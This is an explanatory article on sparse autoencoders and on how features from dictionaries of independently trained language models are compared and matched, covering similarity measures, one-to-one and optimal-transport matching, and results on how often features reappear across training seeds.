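# Matching sparse dictionary features across independently trained language models

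## Sparse dictionaries and the problem of comparing two models

A large language model works on long lists of unlabeled numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few *features* from a large learned set, called a *dictionary*. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. Feature matching is the attempt to pair a feature in one model's dictionary with the feature that does the same job in a separately trained model's dictionary.

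Such pairs are useful in practice because companies keep replacing their models. Suppose an operator has a rule that raises an alarm whenever a feature for requests to hide information fires strongly. When the next model arrives, the operator has to attach the rule to one of its features, without knowing which feature corresponds to the old one or whether any does. At present each new model needs its own SAE and its own set of feature descriptions, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE*. The dictionaries of one public collection, GemmaScope, already hold millions of features to describe. Reliable matching would avoid much of that work, but a wrong match would attach the alarm to the wrong concept.

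### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one, called the *activation*. The vector's length is the model's width, which is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small open model used in much of this research, and thousands in larger models. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers use it to pass information to one another. Most dictionaries in this literature re-express the residual stream at a single layer.

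Reading a model's internal state one unit at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a *neuron* (a single unit inside a layer) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space instead of its own neuron.

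Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The directions then overlap, so one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours, but this interference does little harm when few features are active together. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of *nearly* right-angled directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be at exact right angles.

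The idea that large language models store concepts as directions is a well-supported working assumption, but probably incomplete. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that every feature is a direction, or that all good models share every feature. Like most work on matching features, theirs builds on weaker versions of both ideas.

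### How a sparse autoencoder works

Training an SAE is a search for such directions with no labels to guide it. The first half of the network, the *encoder*, takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a detector for one feature, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The other half, the *decoder*, adds up whatever is active:

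$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, a unit vector, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each feature has a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds to the reconstruction, and two features can match in one and differ in the other. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely splits the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

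Training adjusts the weights to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ with few features active. The older method puts a price on activity, the L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) argued for a more direct rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The main training loss is then the reconstruction error.

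A toy case shows the difference. Take $x = (2.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.1)$, ignore the offsets, and let the dictionary hold four features with directions $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, -0.6, 0.8)$. Say the encoder computes strengths of 1.0, 2.0, 0.1 and 0. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the two largest, and the decoder returns

$$1.0 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2,\ 1.6,\ 0)$$

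with a squared error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The L1 penalty sets no fixed number of active features. The third one stays on only if it removes more error than its activity costs, and at any $\lambda$ of 0.2 or more its best strength is zero. The trouble is that the same price applies to features that ought to be on. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature at right angles to the others comes out 0.1 too weak, however strong it should be. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one of their reasons for TopK.

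TopK is now common, and so is a variant called JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength below a threshold learned separately for each feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses TopK dictionaries for the Qwen and Llama models and JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma. On a given token, hundreds of features are active out of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

The usual measure of fit is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

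$$1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 1, one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a negative score is worse than that guess. Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four models of about one billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and got between 0.81 and 0.87.

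The share of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter more than its size suggests. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. A high reconstruction score also doesn't prove that the features are good, because the loss doesn't measure whether they are meaningful or agree with those in another dictionary. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. Some features also stop firing during training. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of a dictionary's features died this way without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest dictionary with them. A dead feature has no counterpart in any other dictionary,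 so the percentage of matched features depends on whether researchers count the dead ones.

### Why two dictionaries do not line up

Features have no fixed order, so reordering the encoder's detectors and the decoder's directions in the same way doesn't change what the SAE computes. A feature's number is an arbitrary result of the random starting weights, and a rule about "feature 3,051" therefore doesn't identify a corresponding feature in another dictionary, even one for the same model.

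Two models also have different coordinates. Rotating a model's residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would in principle leave the model's behavior unchanged. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that individual coordinates do have some special significance in real models, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. But this does not give two models a common set of axes.

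McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the mismatch in nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random starts. When an SAE from one model was applied directly to the others, its average explained variance ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 depending on the layer, and was negative in all the later layers. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer, which raised the same SAE's explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. So the two models' activations have much the same overall shape once they are rotated into alignment. This is weaker evidence about individual features, because random noise with matching averages and correlations scored 0.94 to 0.98 in a companion experiment on a tiny model. In Pythia, even after the rotation, the average feature's strengths correlated only 0.25 to 0.44 between models.

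A rotation cannot align two models of different widths. Pythia-70m uses 512 numbers per token and Pythia-160m uses 768, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Chen and colleagues fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from the smaller model to the larger and another one back, then fold both maps into the SAE's weights to transfer the whole dictionary. The transferred dictionaries did better than chance but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model, partly because directions from a 512-dimensional space can span at most 512 of the 768 dimensions.

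Different model families also tokenize text differently. Suppose one tokenizer splits *unbelievable* into *un* and *believable*, and another into *unbeliev* and *able*. No token of the first model covers the same letters as a token of the second. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, handle this by adding the next token to whichever model's window holds less text, until both windows cover the same text. In this example, both windows grow to the whole word. They then take each model's activation at the last token of its window and leave the earlier positions in the word out of the comparison. Ognev and colleagues extend the procedure to more than two models.

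### Grades of independence

How many of these obstacles apply depends on how the two dictionaries are related. In the mildest case, researchers retrain the SAE on the same model with a new *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. At the other extreme, the dictionaries come from models built by different companies.

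| Comparison | Obstacles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new dictionary seed | Feature order | Lim and colleagues: three SAEs on Pythia-70m |
| Same recipe, new model seed | Order, coordinates | McCann: nine Pythia-70m models |
| Same family, another size | Order, coordinates, width | Chen and colleagues: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters |
| Different families | Order, coordinates, tokenizer, usually width | Jiralerspong and Bricken: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B |

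A feature that reappears when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed is not an accident of one SAE's training, but only a comparison between models can test whether another model has it. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that new releases often have new architectures, so the operator with the alarm will often face the hardest comparison, between models with different architectures.

Models can also be less independent than the table suggests, most often because they share training data. Lim and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order, which they think probably made the seeds easier to match. The nine Pythia models all learned from one collection of text, the Pile, so if their features agree, the text may be the cause. This shouldn't matter much to the operator, since the next model will probably share a lot of its data with the last one. But it weakens any claim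 that every capable model must form the feature.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even when the models share all their data or one learned from the other's outputs. That definition suits their purpose of tracing where a model's weights came from, but it is too loose for feature matching.

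Language models are now commonly trained on another model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. Google pre-trained Gemma 3 this way, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Meta pruned larger models to make the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 and then, as the PyTorch project describes, trained these versions on the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Zhu and colleagues could trace each layer of the two small models to a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so these models are not independent of it even by the generous definition. A teacher can also pass on more than the visible content of its text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that students can pick up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, and that the two models need not share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Two model families could therefore have some matching features because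 they learned from the same teacher.

Models are most closely related when they are fine-tuned from a common base. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B to the chat versions. After excluding the fewer than 1% of tokens with abnormally large activations, they found that the chat model predicted text about as well with the base SAE's reconstruction as with that of its own SAE. The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart. Agreement between a model and its own fine-tune is therefore normal, and it is not evidence that training from scratch would produce the same features again. A shared base is not always obvious from the models' names. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist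 Party in both Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on the Qwen3 8B base, so the two findings are closer to a single finding.

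## What it means for two features to be the same

Researchers compare features by the direction they add, by when they fire, or by what they do to the model's output. The choice can greatly change how many features match. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on one very small model, TinyStories-1M, changing only the dictionary seed. About 1% of features had a partner in another dictionary with a similarity of at least 0.7 when compared by direction, and about 30% did when compared by firing.

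The percentage of features matched also depends on the rule used to pair them by similarity. Some rules let two features share a partner, others forbid it, and the most flexible ones divide a feature among several partners.

### Three similarities

Let feature $i$ of one dictionary have strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and let feature $j$ of the other have strength $g_j$ and direction $d'_j$, with every direction scaled to length 1. The *decoder cosine* is

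$$s_{\text{dec}}(i,j) = d_i \cdot d'_j$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two feature directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. It can be computed from the SAEs' weights alone, without any text. But it is meaningful only when both directions lie in the same space, so anyone comparing separately trained models must first fit a map between their spaces, such as the rotation McCann used.

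*Activation similarity* compares firing. Researchers run the same text through both dictionaries and record every feature's strength on every token. The familiar version is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

$$r(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f_i - \bar f_i)(g_j - \bar g_j)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(f_i - \bar f_i)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[(g_j - \bar g_j)^2]}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ and the bars stand for averages over tokens. The uncentred version leaves out the subtraction:

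$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i\, g_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]}}$$

Strengths are never negative, so $\rho$ runs from 0 to 1. For rare features $\rho$ and $r$ are nearly equal, but for common ones they can differ a lot. Suppose two features fire independently of each other, always at strength 1. Their $r$ is 0, but their $\rho$ is 0.01 if each fires on 1% of tokens and 0.5 if each fires on half of them. The TinyStories-1M dictionaries have only 64 features, and 16 of them are active on each token, so common features are the norm there. The best one-to-one pairing averages 0.57 by $\rho$ and 0.48 by $r$.

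*Causal similarity* compares what happens when a feature's contribution disappears. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, from the activation $x$ to an output such as the next-token scores. Removing feature $i$ changes that output by

$$e_i(x) = F\big(x - f_i(x)\, d_i\big) - F(x)$$

With $e'_j$ for the same change in the other dictionary, the similarity is

$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_i \cdot e'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_i\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|e'_j\|^2}}$$

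This is the most expensive of the three, because it requires rerunning the later layers for every feature.

### How far the similarities can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose first that every activation is $z$ times a fixed direction, where $z$ varies from token to token. Both dictionaries have two features with that direction, one that fires when $z$ is at most 2 and one that fires when $z$ is larger. The first dictionary's weak-signal feature and the second's strong-signal feature have a decoder cosine of 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. Now suppose that every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. A feature that adds $z g_1$ and a feature that adds $z g_2$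 have a decoder cosine of 0, but their activation similarity is 1 because they always fire together at the same strength.

Causal similarity combines the two. For small changes, $F$ behaves like multiplication by a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, so that $J d_i$ is the change in output produced by a small step along $d_i$. If $J$ is the same for every input, then to first order

$$s_{\text{caus}}(i,j) = \rho(i,j) \cdot \cos(J d_i,\; J d'_j)$$

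So causal similarity can never exceed activation similarity. Two features that rarely fire on the same tokens score low even if they add the same direction. The second factor can differ sharply from the decoder cosine, because later layers may discard some directions and amplify others. Features at right angles can therefore have identical effects, and nearly parallel features can have opposite effects. For example, suppose two features point along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so that their cosine is 0.98. If the output depends on $v$ but not on $u$, removing one feature pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

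In a real model $J$ changes with the input, and removing a strong feature is not a small step, so the formula is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for calculation. It also suggests that the right measure of similarity depends on how the features will be used. An alarm depends only on when a feature fires, so activation similarity is the natural test for it. Steering a model by adding a feature's direction requires the matched features to have similar effects.

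In ordinary dictionaries, different ways of matching features agree more than they do in these constructions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of two SAEs of Pythia-160m once by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors and once by that of their encoder vectors. The two similarities were strongly correlated, and where the matchings chose different partners for a feature, both partners were usually poor matches. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched dictionaries of an image model by decoder cosine, and then by how strongly each of 50,000 images activated each feature. Both matchings ranked the training methods in the same order, which supports using either to compare methods but doesn't show that they pair the same features. Decoder cosine also seems to be a poor guide to a feature's effects, since *Carrying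 Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that it doesn't indicate whether ablating a feature's match changes the output in the same way as ablating the feature itself.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest way to pair features is to give each one its *nearest neighbour*, the most similar feature in the other dictionary, and to keep the pair if the similarity passes a threshold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, do this with decoder cosines and a threshold of 0.7, partly because it is much cheaper than the alternatives and gives a result for each feature separately. A small example shows where it can mislead. Dictionary A has two features, dictionary B has two, and the similarities are:

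| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

When each feature in A is matched to its nearest neighbour in B, A1 and A2 both match B1, and B2 is left unmatched. Matching from B to A gives different pairs, because B1 and B2 are both closest to A1.

A one-to-one rule uses each feature at most once. The greedy version, which *Semantic Convergence* (2025) applies to activation correlations, repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available. Here it matches A1 with B1 at 0.90, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30, for a total of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total. It adds features one at a time and reassigns earlier ones when that raises the total. In this example, it moves A1 to B2 so that A2 can take B1, for a total of 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. With a 0.7 threshold, the greedy rule yields one match and the Hungarian algorithm yields two.

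Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, turn the best one-to-one matching into a single score, the mean correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |d_i \cdot d'_j|$$

Here $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings and $n$ is the size of the smaller dictionary. Because of the absolute value, two exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match, which is questionable for features whose strengths are never negative. The running time of the Hungarian algorithm grows as the cube of $n$. For dictionaries of 65,536 features, computing one score took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

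The choice between these rules hardly matters for equal-sized dictionaries of the same model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, of the features matched by either nearest neighbours or the Hungarian algorithm, 97.8% were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found almost no difference in the share of matched features. The difference should grow when one dictionary is larger. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example in which networks X and Y have three units each and network Z has six. X and Y have nothing in common, but every unit in either one has a perfect partner in Z. Nearest-neighbour scores are then 1 from X to Z, 1 from Y to Z and 0 from X to Y. By the same logic, a very wide dictionary will look like a good match for almost anything unless researchers also run the comparison in the other direction.

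One-to-one matching between equal-sized dictionaries has the opposite weakness, because it gives every feature a partner, however bad. In Paulo and Belrose's test, it paired a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases with one for characters embedded in longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. They call such features orphans, and they count a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings agree on it and both cosines reach 0.7. One-to-one matching also cannot record that two features in one dictionary together correspond to a single feature in the other. The problem predates SAEs. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared units across image-recognition networks and found that where one-to-one partners differed from nearest neighbours, they were often much worse matches. It suggested that the networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same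 subspace.

Two dictionaries can describe the same thing even when their features fail both rules. For example, rotating three mutually perpendicular features by 60 degrees around the diagonal between them produces three new features that span the same three-dimensional space. But no original feature has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the new ones, so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in real dictionaries. The features that almost never reappear when a dictionary is trained with a new seed lie, as a group, in a lower-dimensional region that does reappear.

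Two dictionaries can also get a low matching score because they have more features than the data needs. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 true features and trained dictionaries of 160 features on it. Each dictionary matched the true features with a score of 0.95, but the dictionaries matched one another with a score of only 0.77. Several learned features were comparably good versions of the same true feature, and different runs learned different versions.

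### Dividing a feature among several partners

*Optimal transport* allows a feature to have more than one partner. Khosla and Williams explain it as a shipping problem. Each feature of the first dictionary is a warehouse with stock to send, each feature of the second is a warehouse that needs stock, and shipping between dissimilar features costs more. The solution is the cheapest plan that empties every sender and fills every receiver. If the dictionaries have the same size and every warehouse sends or needs the same amount, splitting shipments doesn't lower the total cost, and the cheapest plan is the best one-to-one matching. If the sizes differ, some shipments have to be split. In the example with X, Y and Z, transport gives Z a similarity of 0.5 to both X and Y.

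Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its share of its dictionary's total *energy*, where a feature's energy is the average of its squared activation strength. A feature that fires often and strongly therefore counts for more than one that hardly fires.

1. Run the same text through both dictionaries. The average squares of the strengths give the weights $a_i$ and $b_j$, and the average products give the cost of each pair, $c_{ij} = 2(1 - \rho(i,j))$.
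2. Fill a table with the starting values $a_i\, b_j\, e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses.
3. Rescale each row to add up to $a_i$, then each column to add up to $b_j$, and repeat until both conditions hold. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm.
4. Divide row $i$ of the finished table $P$ by $a_i$. The result is the fraction of feature $i$ that goes to each partner.

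The finished table minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} c_{ij} P_{ij} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The second term is an entropy penalty, which measures how far $P$ is from spreading every feature over all partners in proportion to their weights. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the plan approaches the one that minimizes the total $\sum c_{ij} P_{ij}$, while a large $\varepsilon$ spreads every feature across the whole of the other dictionary. This total measures how much the two dictionaries disagree, and researchers can break it down by feature to see where the disagreement comes from.

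### A split and an absorption by hand

Suppose dictionary A has a feature for legal language that fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. Dictionary B has a feature for contracts that fires on 64 of those tokens and a feature for court rulings that fires on the other 36. All three add the same direction. The activation similarities are

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{100 \times 64}} = 0.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{36}{\sqrt{100 \times 36}} = 0.6$$

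The contracts feature is the legal feature's nearest neighbour by activation similarity. A threshold of 0.7 keeps that pair and discards the pair with court rulings, so the result looks like an ordinary match. If an operator moved an alarm from the legal feature to the contracts feature, it would miss 36% of the tokens it used to catch. Decoder cosines can't distinguish the two candidates, because both have a cosine of 1 with the legal feature. The transport plan assigns 64% of the legal feature to contracts and 36% to court rulings, which is the true division.

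When a feature splits, a part that carries a share $s$ of the original feature's energy has a similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ to the original, so it passes a 0.7 threshold only if it carries at least 49% of the energy. If the feature splits into three equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.58, so none passes. The matching procedure then counts the concept as missing from the other dictionary, even though the three parts together cover every token on which the original feature is active.

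Absorption is harder to notice. Let A have a general feature for words that start with L, which fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a specific feature for *lion*, which fires with strength 1 on 20 of them. Their directions are at right angles. In B, the general feature fires only on the 80 other tokens. On the 20 *lion* tokens, a single feature adds both directions at once, with strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but on each *lion* token A has a total strength of 2 and B has 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours B. The activation similarities are:

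| | B: general feature without *lion* | B: combined *lion* feature |
|---|---|---|
| A: general feature | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| A: *lion* feature | 0 | 1 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs general with general at 0.89 and *lion* with *lion* at 1. Both pairs easily pass the threshold, but the result doesn't show that B's general feature never fires on *lion*. The transport plan does show this. The general and *lion* features have energies of 100 and 20 in A, and 80 and 40 in B. The optimal plan sends 80 units from A's general feature to B's general feature, and 20 units from each of A's features to B's *lion* feature. It therefore moves 20% of A's general feature to B's *lion* feature, which is exactly the share that B's *lion* feature absorbed.

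These results depend on idealized conditions. Each example contains only the features involved, whereas a full dictionary has thousands of others among which the plan could divide the same weight. The split allowed only one plan because a single sender had to fill two receivers. The absorption result holds exactly only as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, and only with activation costs. Suvorikova and colleagues give a counterexample with causal costs, in which the general feature fires twice as strongly as the specific one and the two push the output in opposite directions. The minimum-cost plan then sends the whole specific feature to the leftover general one. If the true absorbed share were 20%, the plan would give an estimate of 25%.

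### Transport plans for trained dictionaries

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to 35 SAEs. Five are the TinyStories-1M dictionaries with 64 features. The rest come from GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and TinyStories-33M, with five seeds at each of two dictionary sizes, 3,072 and 6,144. They compared only dictionaries from the same model and of the same size. In principle, the calculation extends to different models with a common tokenizer, because the activation costs need only firing strengths on the same tokens.

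In TinyStories-1M, a feature in one dictionary partially matches a feature in another. Both respond most to *mom*, *dad* and *my*. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first feature's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight, because the second has about 1.8 times as large a share of its dictionary's energy. The rest of the second feature's weight corresponds to other features. Whether the two are "the same" therefore depends on which feature the comparison starts from, and a single similarity score does not show this. The percentages describe firing on one kind of text, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that they do not establish that the features have the same meaning or effect.

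The choice of $\varepsilon$ strongly affects how divided features appear. A useful check is to match a dictionary with itself, where every feature should keep all its weight. For TinyStories-1M the results were:

| $\varepsilon$ | Weight that stays on the same feature when a dictionary is matched with itself | Effective number of partners per feature between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
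| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

The larger dictionaries did worse on this check. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, features kept 73–81% of their weight on their identical copies in GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M, but only 28–29% in Pythia, with the rest going to the wrong partners. A plan that spreads a feature over several partners is therefore weak evidence of a real split until someone has compared it with the self-match.

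A drawback of energy weighting is that it can obscure disagreement about rare features. In the three larger models, between 2 and 16 features carried half of a dictionary's energy. These features fired in most documents and often responded to punctuation and function words, but they accounted for only 16–29% of the disagreement between seeds. The lowest-energy features, which together carried 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. A feature for something rare, like the operator's requests to hide information, would probably be in this low-energy group. It would contribute little to the total score, even though disagreement in this group is highest relative to its energy.

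Agreement also depends on the text. In TinyStories-1M, the five dictionaries disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, and all ten pairs of seeds showed the difference. About 64% of it came from changes in how much each feature fired, and 36% from changes in which features fired together. In the larger models, ten-seed estimates of the overall difference were compatible with zero. In GPT-2's smaller dictionaries, this was because the two components had opposite signs and nearly cancelled. Individual correspondences still changed in each of the larger settings, where between 55 and 73 of the 120 tested differed significantly between the two topics. Someone who matches features on ordinary web text and then monitors, say, medical conversations may be relying on correspondences that no longer hold.

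Small samples can also miss rare but influential text, which can make the stated error margins wrong. In a simulation, one influential kind of document appeared with a probability of 0.5%. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no example of it, and the error margins were wrong for all 145. With 4,096 documents per sample, the margins were right 93.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

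### Transport between contexts

Activation similarity requires two features to fire on the same tokens. A feature that fires on *lawyer* and one that fires on *attorney* therefore score as dissimilar, even though they respond to nearly the same thing. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) addresses this by using optimal transport to move weight between the contexts in which two features fire. Suvorikova and colleagues instead move weight between the features of two dictionaries.

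One method collects the tokens on which each feature fires most strongly and weights them by firing strength. It represents every token by the model's hidden state at one reference layer, so that features from different layers become clouds of weighted points in the same space. The distance between two features is the least movement of weight needed to turn one cloud into the other. Tokens in similar contexts have similar hidden states, so two features can be close without sharing any tokens. Each feature's match is the nearest one by this distance.

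Cao and colleagues also prove that sampling error cannot change such a match if the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up is more than twice the largest error in the estimated distances. For example, if the best candidate is at a distance of 0.30 and the next is at 0.50, the match holds as long as every estimate is less than 0.10 from its true value. Matches with a small gap should be reported with a warning.

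In their tests, they matched features between layers of one model, and a language model judged whether separately written descriptions of the two features were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it accepted 58.6% of their matches, compared with 20.4% for decoder cosine. Between layers 12 and 25, the figures were 33.6% and 10.0%. The advantage was much smaller between neighbouring layers of GPT-2, where the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. Some features in an early layer may have no counterpart in a late one, so the low figures for distant layers may not be entirely due to matching errors. The method still picks a single nearest neighbour for each feature, so in the legal-language example it too would report one partner and omit the other.

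## How far two dictionaries of the same model agree

Two dictionaries of the same model can match on only 40% of their features, so a 40% match between two models' dictionaries does not by itself show that the models represent different concepts. To measure how much of the mismatch comes from SAE training, researchers train several dictionaries on one model's activations and change only the dictionary's seed. The agreement among these dictionaries is a baseline for every comparison between models.

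Early results suggested that the mismatch was small. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found that standard SAEs learned similar features from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose, who later got much lower figures, put the overlap in this and another early paper above 90%. They suggest that the earlier dictionaries agreed more because they were smaller and used ReLU instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation for this paper, since its dictionaries started with 46,080 features and Paulo and Belrose's main dictionaries had 32,768. After training, the dictionary that Braun and colleagues studied most closely still had about 26,000 live features.

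### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately), using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under their strict criterion, a feature counted as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner in the other SAE, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

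Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a counterpart in each new run, only about 1% would still lack one after eight comparisons, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline much better than one that reaches zero.

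Many features found in only one run are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted which text would activate the feature. Features found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language and scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.27. A dictionary can therefore miss a concept that another dictionary of the same model has a clear feature for.

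Agreement also depended on the training settings:

| Change | Effect on the share of matched features |
|---|---|
| More features in the dictionary | Lower |
| More active features per token | Lower |
| Longer training | Higher |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | Higher |
| First or last layers instead of middle ones | Lower |

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training tends to increase absorption but made their dictionaries agree more.

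### Which features come back

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated each feature's chance of reappearing in another dictionary. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features were near one extreme or the other: 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% in at most 5%. They call the first group stable and the second unstable.

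Typical unstable features fire on words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones fire on phrases such as "so as to" or on words related to peace and calm. Among the well-scoring descriptions, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable and unstable features apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

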